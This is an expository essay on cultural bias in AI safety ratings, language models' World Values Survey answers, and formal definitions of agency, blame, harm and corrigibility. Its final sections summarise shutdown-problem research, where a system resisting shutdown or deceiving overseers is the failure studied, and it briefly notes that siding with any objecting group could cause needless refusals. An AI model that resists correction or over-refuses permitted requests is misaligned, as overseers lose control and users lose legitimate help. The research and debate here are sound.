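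Finding suitable raters is harder than paying them. DIVE's ethnic categories suit Britain and the United States, but in India caste or religion may matter more. Local raters may also be unrepresentative of their country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering ten countries, had two native speakers review every item, but warns that these reviewers were highly educated. Filling quotas through online platforms would also miss most people in groups such as the Ngöbe or the Yasawans.

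Developers can also keep disagreement in the data by publishing every rating with the rater's background. The label on the joke about the dead man would then be "one of seven" and "three of three" instead of "safe". A developer could use this information to set different rules in different countries, or to treat a group's unanimous objection as a warning. However, detailed backgrounds make raters easier to identify, so raters would lose some privacy.

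To save money, developers could send only the sensitive items to more raters. Disagreement among the first few raters can reveal these items, but not when the raters all come from the same group. For example, the eight secular raters agreed completely about the comment on the Catholic Church. Saakyan and colleagues therefore trained models to identify culturally sensitive items. The better model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Half the test items were sensitive, so flagging every item would have scored 0.67. Models trained on D3 also failed to find sensitive items in two other datasets, so this method can't yet replace having varied raters from the start.

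None of these methods determines what a developer should do when groups disagree. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that calls something unsafe could lead to censorship and needless refusals. One of their examples is a message congratulating Uganda on fighting back against "violent homosexuality". In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters called it harmful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant. Blocking whatever any group finds harmful would remove this message, but also the complaint about the Catholic Church.

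## Whose concepts language models reproduce

Raters shape a language model only towards the end of its training. Before that, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written in English by people in rich countries, so its answers may reflect those writers' ideas of right and wrong. To test this, researchers give models questionnaires that people in many countries have already answered, and look for the population whose answers are closest to the model's.

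### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Most of these comparisons use the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults in more than 60 countries. Researchers give the model the survey's questions with the same answer options. Because its answers can vary, they usually ask each question repeatedly and record how often the model picks each option. They then compare those rates with the share of a country's respondents who picked each option.

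Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), use the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other:

distance = total of (share of answers moved × steps moved) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In one country, 60% of people choose the first option and 40% the second, while the model always chooses the second. Moving 60% of the answers by one step makes the two sets match, so the distance is 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2. If the model always chose the fourth option, the distance would be (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) ÷ 3, or about 0.87.

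A model that always gives the same answer can't fully match the answers of a country where people disagree. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, a model that always says yes is 0.38 away from their answers, and no other fixed answer would be closer.

### The first evidence of a WEIRD bias

Atari, Xue and colleagues objected in *Which Humans?* (2023) that AI researchers repeatedly compared models with "humans" without saying which ones. They gave the World Values Survey to a model they call only "GPT", which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared the model's answers on 262 items with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

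The researchers also calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with the average human answers in each nation. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, this correlation tended to be weaker where the distance was greater (r = −0.70). Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how closely the model's answers resembled human ones.

Distance from the United States may not be the real cause. Resemblance correlated even more strongly with national income per person (0.85). Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 questions in 64 countries and analyzed all five WEIRD traits together. Only being rich and being Western predicted a closer match, and wealth was the stronger predictor. The model matched East Asian countries and Russia fairly well. Zhou and colleagues analyzed each trait separately, using more of the survey, and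 found that GPT-3.5's resemblance to a country rose most with democracy and much less with wealth. Rich countries also tend to be democratic and well educated, so these influences are hard to separate with so few countries.

Atari and colleagues also gave the model two tasks that come closer to testing concepts. In one, it picked the two most closely related of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". Hair can be paired with beard because they belong to the same category, or with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, who tend to choose by category.

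In the other task, about the self, the researchers asked the model for ten ways an average person might complete "I am…". Like Western people's answers, the completions mostly described personal characteristics and seldom mentioned relationships or social roles. This is the most direct evidence that GPT-3.5 reproduced a Western idea of a person. However, the prompt was in English, so "an average person" may have suggested an English speaker. The researchers also counted "I am a football player" as a personal characteristic, though it could equally describe a role in a team.

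### Estimating moral values in 48 countries

A model whose own answers are WEIRD could still predict other people's accurately. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on the six moral foundations, and compared the predictions with the answers of 90,802 people from those countries. They ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

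*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western countries when the researchers repeated the test in local languages, with 4,666 new participants in nine countries. A questionnaire based on the theory of morality as cooperation produced the same pattern.

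A model that gave every country nearly the same scores would make errors similar to those Zewail and colleagues call stereotyping. In the earlier study of 25 populations, scores on all six foundations tended to rise with cultural distance from the United States. Identical estimates for every country would therefore tend to be too high for Western countries and too low for the rest. If that rise comes partly from respondents' habit of agreeing with survey statements, the models may have estimated people's values better than the raw scores suggest.

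### Flattened differences

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly for such flattening by telling small and large versions of three models to answer the moral foundations questionnaire as people from 19 countries, 50 times per country. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less between countries than people's did, especially on loyalty and authority. Mistral 7B's answers differed detectably between countries on only two of the 36 statements.

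Qwen 2.5 7B flattened the differences less. Its answers differed detectably on 34 statements, though some of those differences may be in the wrong direction.

Larger models were not reliably better. Here are the average distances from the human answers, where lower is closer:

| Model family | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.64 (3.1 8B) | 2.01 (3.3 70B) |
| Mistral | 3.49 (7B) | 1.04 (123B) |
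| Qwen 2.5 | 0.82 (7B) | 1.14 (72B) |

The unit of these distances is unclear. Some exceed 4, the largest possible average difference on a scale from 1 to 5, so the figures are useful only for comparison with one another.

The results do not support Münker's conclusion that the models represent Western countries better. The models' answers were slightly closer on average to those from the five African countries (a distance of 1.42) than to those from the five European ones (1.57). Llama 3.3 70B was closest to the Nigerian answers and farthest from the Japanese, while Mistral 7B was closest to the Japanese and farthest from the Egyptian. Egyptians had agreed with the questionnaire's statements more than almost anyone, and the Japanese had agreed less. The most likely explanation is that Llama gave high scores for every country and Mistral gave low ones, in which case these matches would not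 show that either model reproduces Nigerian or Japanese morality.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question. They asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 acts are, using the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country but not naming the country. The model's answers varied by language, but matched people's answers most closely for English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers also differed less between WEIRD and other countries than people's answers did, while differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

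Most of this compression came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. The model also condemned bribery and tax evasion to almost the same degree in every language. On political violence, however, its answers varied more between countries than people's did, so even this one model did not compress variation on every topic.

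Some of the compression comes from the method. Kenyans gave 86% of their interviews in English, so the model's score for Kenya consists mostly of the same English answers as its score for Britain. The study is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-4o-mini cannot distinguish the two countries than that changing the language does not make a model reproduce local moral views.

### Naming the country

Telling a model which country to consider brings its answers closer to those of people there than changing the language does. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of five OpenAI models, from the GPT-3 to the GPT-4 generation. Their default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the later models' answers closer to those of its people in 71–81% of cases, but did not remove the Western default.

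Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested more recent models on 101 survey questions in 12 countries besides the United States. They compared four prompts: one only translated the question, one added the user's country, one told the model to answer as someone from that country, and one asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Here is how much closer each prompt brought the model to the human answers than a plain English question did (negative numbers mean it moved away):

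| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best result is modest, with prediction reducing GPT-5.4's average distance from 0.343 to 0.270. However, the researchers compared a single answer per question with a whole population, so part of the remaining distance was unavoidable. Gemini's result is less reliable because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

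The improvement was greatest on religion. The models did worse on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Prediction helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and very little for Britain, Canada and the United States. This is consistent with the models' default answers already being close to Western opinion.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. But the three models were small, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a large model trained mainly on Arabic or Hindi text would perform. Developers have since released stronger general models, and these figures may not hold for them.

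### Answers that match no population

Some researchers doubt that models reproduce any population's values. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that models' answers are strongly biased and vary little on each topic, but that the direction of the bias changes randomly between topics. On this view, a model that answers one question as Swedes do may not resemble any population on the next.

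*Which Humans?* itself provides some support for this. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, GPT-3.5 lay outside the human range on the third and fourth. *AI Psychometrics* reports that several earlier models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did, which a simple WEIRD bias also does not predict.

The two readings are partly compatible, because the population a model most resembles can still differ from it a lot. A model at a distance of 0.30 from Americans and 0.40 from Ethiopians, for example, is closer to Americans but not much like either.

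They do disagree about whether the pattern is systematic, and the correlation of −0.70 is weaker evidence on this than it looks. Countries' answers differ largely along a few broad lines, such as from religious to secular. A model with random biases would probably lean towards one end of these lines by chance, and its resemblance to countries would then rise or fall steadily with their position. Chance would not explain different models leaning the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen all resembled Western and democratic countries more than others, though to different degrees. This favours a systematic bias, though less strongly if the models learned from some of the same text, as they probably did.

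### Whether a less WEIRD model is better

Matching the rest of the world more closely would not always improve a language model. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a man is justified in beating his wife, it answered "never". In New Zealand, 91% of people gave the same answer, compared with 23% in Tajikistan.

They therefore also measured how often models' survey answers conflicted with human rights. Three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, judged every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, and the majority decided. Resemblance to democratic countries is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship. The other columns show the percentage of answers that violated each document:

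| Model | Resemblance to democratic countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.38 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model overall, did about as badly as Qwen on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and worst of all the models on the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration. Both it and BLOOM also produced responses agreeing that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

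The measurements are rough too. In a check of 150 answers, the judges were wrong about 9% of the time, mostly on cases that had also divided the human checkers. That error rate is larger than the biggest gap between models on the Universal Declaration, which was under four percentage points. The judges also counted some factual reports as violations. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although reporting that elections are unfair doesn't imply approving of it.

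There is little evidence that making a model less WEIRD generally makes it less egalitarian, but on particular questions it can. For example, a model that gave each country's majority answer would condemn wife-beating less firmly in Tajikistan than in New Zealand.

A model can describe people's values without adopting them. A sociologist may want it to predict Tajik answers accurately, but a woman in Tajikistan who asks for help with a violent husband does not need advice based on the national average, and she may well be among the 23%. People burdened by unequal rules also use these systems, so there is a strong case for keeping equal treatment as the default even where most respondents reject it.

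Zhou and colleagues note that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and that the regional charters protect many of the same rights, although the African one gives more weight to collective rights. These documents are therefore a better common standard than American opinion, even if a critic could call them Western values under another name. But they leave many disagreements open, including how far an accident excuses someone and whether silence about a dangerous mixture of medicines is as bad as recommending it. A developer could make a model less WEIRD on these questions without giving up equality.

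### What survey answers leave out

Agreement on a survey is weak evidence of a shared concept. Two people may both answer that abortion is never justifiable, one because they regard a fetus as a person and the other because they think sex should have consequences. A model that gives the same answer could be reproducing either person's reasoning, or neither's. The World Values Survey also has no questions about whether the sea can act or whether a dead husband can suffer, so a model could match a country's answers on every item and still differ on what can act or be harmed.

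A score also may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), however, reports moderate reliability across different wordings for tests of sexism, racism and morality. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) averages a model's answers over ten versions of the instructions, which reduces the influence of any one wording. A stable answer may still have a different basis from a human one.

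Another approach is to look inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model that has captured the structure of human morality should have an identifiable internal pattern for each moral foundation. Such patterns would be better evidence about structure than survey answers, but they might still reflect only how English-language writers talk about care or loyalty.

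Researchers could also test models with the experiments used to distinguish people's concepts. They could give a model pairs of stories that differ only in whether a harm was deliberate, and measure how much its judgement changes. They could then ask it to predict Yasawans' answers and check whether intention affects those predictions less than it affected the model's own judgements. Because the model may have learned from the published studies, researchers would need to write new stories and collect Yasawans' answers to them for comparison.

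## Formal definitions of agent, intent, harm and human control

Some AI researchers define agency, blame or harm mathematically, so that they can prove things about a system or program it to avoid doing harm. Somebody has to fill in the terms of these definitions, such as who can be harmed and what an act should be compared with, and people in different societies may fill them in differently. A formula may therefore reflect one society's views, even though it looks more impartial than a rater or a model trained on English text.

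### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. In simplified symbols, where π is the system's rule for choosing actions:

π(effects A) ≠ π(effects B), for some change from A to B that the system can learn about

Their example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts heading left, it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe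 is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

A person easily passes this test. A fisherman who learns that one bay has no fish will try another. A clan can pass it too. Suppose a clan demands compensation for every killing to prevent feuds. If the payments began to cause feuds and the elders dropped the rule, the clan would have adapted. Kenton and colleagues give a firm setting its prices as an example of an agent. Rain, at least as a meteorologist understands it, fails the test because it falls the same way whether it helps the crops or ruins them.

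Whether something counts as an agent can depend on what is included in the system. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, its thermostat would keep working as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Someone who believes that ancestors send rain to reward good conduct could similarly argue that the rain and the ancestors together are an agent. The definition does not settle where to draw the system's boundary or whether the ancestors exist.

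This definition does not require consciousness. The mouse needs to be "aware" of a change only in the sense that its behaviour adjusts to it. In this respect the definition is closer to the directedness that Ngöbe participants talked about than to the American students' question of whether an animal knows what it is doing. But an orderly change such as the tide, which could count as directedness for the Ngöbe, would not pass the definition's test.

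Other recent definitions of agency require less or more. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) doubt that one definition is enough and describe seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner both count as simple agents, but a grain of sand drifting in a current does not. Chai and Railton add communication and joint planning only for more sophisticated agents, whereas the Ngöbe participants might have treated interaction as more basic to agency.

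At the other extreme, *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) tries to define the kind of agency that matters for morality and responsibility. It describes systems whose behaviour is not a function of their observable state alone. An observer would find this much harder to test for than a property that can be checked by moving some cheese.

### Mechanistic and volitional agency

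Whether a system is an agent and whether anyone can blame it are separate questions. The computer scientist Jessica Dai examines both in *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which contrasts two views of agency. On the mechanistic view, an agent is something that can act on information. Dai takes the details from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, for whom an agent represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts when the two don't match. A simple robot meets this definition, and a language model plausibly does too, with its prompt and fine-tuning supplying the goal.

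The volitional view, which Dai draws from Charles Taylor, defines an agent as something that actively makes decisions in line with its own desires. Dai thinks AI systems do not meet this definition. If so, an AI system is the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decided how to build it, and those it harms should ask whether that process was legitimate.

Not all mechanistic agents can be blamed for what they do. For blame, List and Pettit also require that the agent faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. Dai argues that AI systems lack the necessary control, so they are not moral agents on either view. Kenton and colleagues' definition is mechanistic, so a court would be misusing the definition if it used it to decide who should pay for an accident.

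Dai traces the ethics of the mechanistic view to Plato and that of the volitional view to Aristotle. In both views, agency depends on something inside the agent, either information processing or desire. The pair omits the relational view that anthropologists attribute to animists, so it does not cover all the ideas of agency that people hold.

### Blame

For blame itself, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a formula that compares what someone did with what they could have done instead:

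blame = δ × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

Here δ is how much more likely the act made the bad outcome, compared with the alternative, and the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person. Neither can be negative. N is larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N makes a high cost less of an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the most blame is used.

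Suppose a man burns the stubble on his land, with a 4% chance that the fire will spread to his neighbour's field. Clearing the stubble by hand would have been safe but taken 5 more units of effort. If N is 20, his blame is 0.04 × (20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.03. Another man tries to burn down the field, with a 90% chance of success. Going home would have taken no more effort, so his blame is 0.90.

These figures stay the same if the first fire spreads and rain puts out the second, because the formula uses only what people could expect beforehand. By this measure, the failed arsonist is still 30 times as blameworthy as the man whose accident destroyed the field. The Yasawans would presumably disagree, since they judged accidents slightly worse than failed attempts.

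However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame as only one part of moral responsibility, alongside intention and causation, and causation does depend on what happened. A society that cares more about outcomes could keep all three definitions and differ only in giving causation more weight. They expect an AI system to concentrate on the forward-looking parts, especially blame. This makes sense for a system choosing its own actions, since it doesn't yet know the outcome. But if a system advising clans on compensation after a death did the same, it would be siding with societies that give outcomes less weight.

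A less obvious choice is which probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies the formula use the probability the driver should have assigned to one. But people disagree about what a reasonable person should believe. Where people believe that an angry thought can injure a neighbour, a reasonable person would give that injury some probability, and the formula would then assign a man blame for his anger.

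The formula also gives different results for individuals and groups. If a hundred fishermen all overfish and the stock collapses, each one's δ is close to zero, because the others would have destroyed the stock anyway. If the fishermen are treated as a single agent, their blame is close to 1, because together they could have saved it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this gap disconcerting and leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. Some clans hold all their members liable.

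### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention asks whether someone would still have acted if the result had been guaranteed anyway. In words and symbols, a person who does *a* intends a set of results if:

value of *a* ≤ value of the best alternative, with those results guaranteed

The set must also be the smallest for which this holds, so that side effects don't count as intended. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one does not intend that person's death, because they would have diverted it even if that person had been certain to survive.

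The alternatives come from a "reference set", which is how other people's expectations enter the definition. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs with the same pay. The pay is worth 5 to him, and working is worth −1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first, worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

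If the alternative is having no job, guaranteeing him the pay would bring the value of having no job only to 5, while guaranteeing both the pay and his girlfriend's admiration would bring it to 8. He therefore intends both. But if everyone expected him to take the second job, that job becomes the alternative. Guaranteeing his girlfriend's admiration would bring its value to 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9, so he intends only to impress her.

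The formula assigns him a different intention in a community where sons are expected to please their parents than it would elsewhere, even though his desires and his choice are the same in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of dependence, and suggest that the reference set may need to include what society views as the moral choice.

### Harm compared with a default action

The best-known formal definition of harm also depends on a comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as how much better off someone would have been if the AI system had taken some default action:

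harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(act))

U is the person's utility, a number that measures how well things turn out by their own preferences. The average covers what would probably have happened under the default, according to a causal model of the situation. Because of the "max", cases where the act helped don't cancel out cases where it hurt.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Treatment 2.

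The same formula can be applied to a chatbot whose user mentions two medicines that are dangerous together. Suppose that 10% of people who take both have a serious reaction, with a utility of 0, and that everyone else has a utility of 1. Suppose also that users always follow the chatbot's advice. Here is the expected harm of two things the chatbot might do, under two default actions:

| Default action | Saying nothing to a user who plans to take both | Recommending both to a user who had no such plan |
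|---|---|---|
| Answer only the question asked | 0 | 0.10 |
| Warn of any danger | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the first default, saying nothing is the default action, so its harm must be zero. Under the second, the user would have been safe, and the harm is 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 0.10. The medicines, the users and their preferences are the same in both rows.

The first row fits people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it. In the second row the two acts are equally harmful, which is how the Tseltal Maya participants judged such cases. Anyone who chooses the default action therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters.

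### Victims and causes

The result depends just as much on who counts as a possible victim. Richens and colleagues write about a single "user", but one could add up the harm to several people. Suppose the widow in Bhubaneswar eats fish and the default is a vegetarian meal. If only she can be a victim and the fish does her no harm, the total is 0. Now suppose her dead husband also counts, and the meal has a 30% chance of leading her to do something that offends his spirit. If offence lowers his utility from 1 to 0, the harm is 0.30.

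The causal model can undo this. If the husband counts but fish has no effect on how widows behave, the harm returns to 0.

An AI system that calculates harm may use its own causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm within the system's internal model, relative to a baseline decision. A system that had learned no connection between meals and spirits would calculate that the widow's meal was harmless, even if her neighbours believed otherwise.

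Richens and colleagues add one more adjustable number, λ, for how strongly a system should avoid harm:

adjusted utility = U − λ × harm

If λ is 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. If λ is 1, Treatment 2 falls to 0.7. People who agree about what is harmful can still disagree about λ, which would again be a difference of use.

### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, openly accept that the answer can depend on local expectations. Instead of a default action, they use a default utility, *d*, which is roughly how well off someone can expect to be. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

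1. The person ends up below the default: U(actual outcome) < *d*.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One of their examples is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. Suppose the waiter's utility is 0.8 with a tip and 0.6 without. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, *d* is 0.8, so the customer harms the waiter because 0.6 is less than 0.8. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the causes and utilities are the same but *d* is 0.6, so there is no harm.

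Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. They think that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be disagreeing about the default, and that "reasonable people can disagree" about it. Using a default utility also avoids a problem with using a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the reaction does not count as harm under a definition that takes following the guidelines as the default, because the doctor did that. It does count as harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition, which would therefore better suit a society with strict liability, where people are liable for injuries even if they followed the rules.

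The classification of harm also depends on which options are included. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its passenger, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or the vehicle, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because hitting the vehicle would have been worse. Bob thinks he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. Adding that option makes the result strict harm. The manufacturer and Bob can use the same definition and still disagree, but they can see that they disagree about which options to include.

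### Attempts to do without a default

Recent work tries to avoid choosing a default. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a cycle. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. They prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which never produces a cycle. Comparing all three treatments with one fixed default would also give each a single score, but someone would have to choose the default.

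Expected utility removes the need for that choice, but it cannot distinguish a treatment that fails to save 20% of patients from one that kills 20%, which was the distinction Richens and colleagues wanted to capture. Someone must also still decide whose utility counts.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a person as harmed if the action that works better on average leaves them worse off than an alternative would have. The harm rate is the share of people harmed in this way. This definition doesn't rely on social expectations, but the average still depends on which outcomes the researchers measure and for whom.

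### Whom a controllable system obeys

Researchers who want AI systems to remain under human control usually try to make them corrigible, meaning that the systems let people correct or shut them down. Definitions of corrigibility assume a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the system acts.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the original criteria for corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version mentions only a shutdown button and does not specify who may press it. Thorstad replaces the button with a request and requires the system to obey only in certain circumstances, *C*.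 The later definitions are more general and leave more for others to decide.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a corrigible system five goals in strict order of priority:

U = α₁ × deference + α₂ × access to the off switch + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × caution + α₅ × usefulness

The weights, α₁ to α₅, are far enough apart that usefulness can't outweigh the safety goals. The system scores +1 for deference if it waits for a human to answer ON or OFF, and −1 if it goes ahead or shuts itself down. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, a system that maximizes U always waits.

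Waiting does not guarantee a good result, since the human may answer ON to something harmful. Nayebi therefore borrows two further conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). "Vigilance" means that the human answers OFF whenever stopping would be better, and "caution" means that shutting down immediately would not be harmful on average. Carey and Everitt call both conditions value-laden because the definitions refer to what the human really wants. They do not consider obedience value-laden, but a system can't obey without knowing whose orders count.

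Nayebi's game has one human, and *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) likewise describes an agent that helps "the principal" to correct its mistakes. The Whanganui River has two human representatives, who hold office jointly. If a system managed the river's land and one representative answered ON and the other OFF, the definition would not determine whether the system should stop. The mathematics would allow stopping when either says OFF, which would let each representative block any action, or only when both do, which would let each keep the system running.

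Ordinary commercial systems have the same problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the developer, the company deploying the system, its operator and the end user may all have a claim on it, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a moral and political choice. In a family where elders make medical decisions, the "end user" may not be the person typing.

### What people want from AI

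People may also differ in how much they want to control AI at all. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal future AI system for one of six purposes, such as managing a home or teaching. Participants rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected with it, from 1 to 5, and chose between pairs of features:

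| Preference | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose autonomy over little autonomy (%) | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| Chose feelings over no feelings (%) | 24 | 44 | 82 |

Group membership accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings of connection, but only 5% for control. Chinese participants rated control lower and connection higher, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the results. They still rated control well above the middle of the scale. However, each rating came from a single question, and the Chinese words for "control" and "connection" may have different connotations. The Chinese participants were also younger and more often male, although the differences in ratings remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with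 AI.

Ge and colleagues explain the pattern by independent and interdependent views of the self. This is plausible, but they measured how people see themselves in relation to their surroundings only in a separate pilot study. Vignoles and colleagues found seven separate contrasts, which also suggests that a single contrast between independence and interdependence is too simple.

The study is weak evidence about corrigibility in particular, because the researchers asked about everyday products, not about shutting down a dangerous system. Someone can want a household assistant with feelings and autonomy and still insist on being able to turn it off.

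### Origin, content and open parameters

Ge and colleagues argue that the American focus on controlling AI comes from a view of the self as independent. If they are right, that would explain where the idea of corrigibility came from, but it would not show that the idea is wrong for people elsewhere. To show that, a critic would have to find something in the definition of corrigibility that those people would reject, such as the assumption of a single principal. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent draws on Western philosophy and economics, but it applies as easily to a clan as to a person.

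Defenders of formal definitions can also argue that a formula with open parameters is neutral, because each society can choose who counts as a victim and which defaults and probabilities to use. Even the widow's meal fits the formula for harm. Beckers and colleagues add that people can't properly debate whether an act was harmful until they state what they think caused what. Making these choices explicit is an advantage over telling raters to look for "harmful" content, which leaves them all hidden.

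But the default action is a parameter that someone has to set before the chatbot can calculate anything. That person will usually work for the developer, and most users will never learn that there was a choice.

Some moral views also can't be expressed by changing the parameters. If people in Bhubaneswar condemn the widow's meal as a breach of duty, and not because anyone is worse off, the meal has zero harm under any default or causal model. They could give the broken duty a utility of its own, but "harm" would then mean little more than "wrong". The same problem might arise for the Chinese students' judgment that spitting is uncultured.

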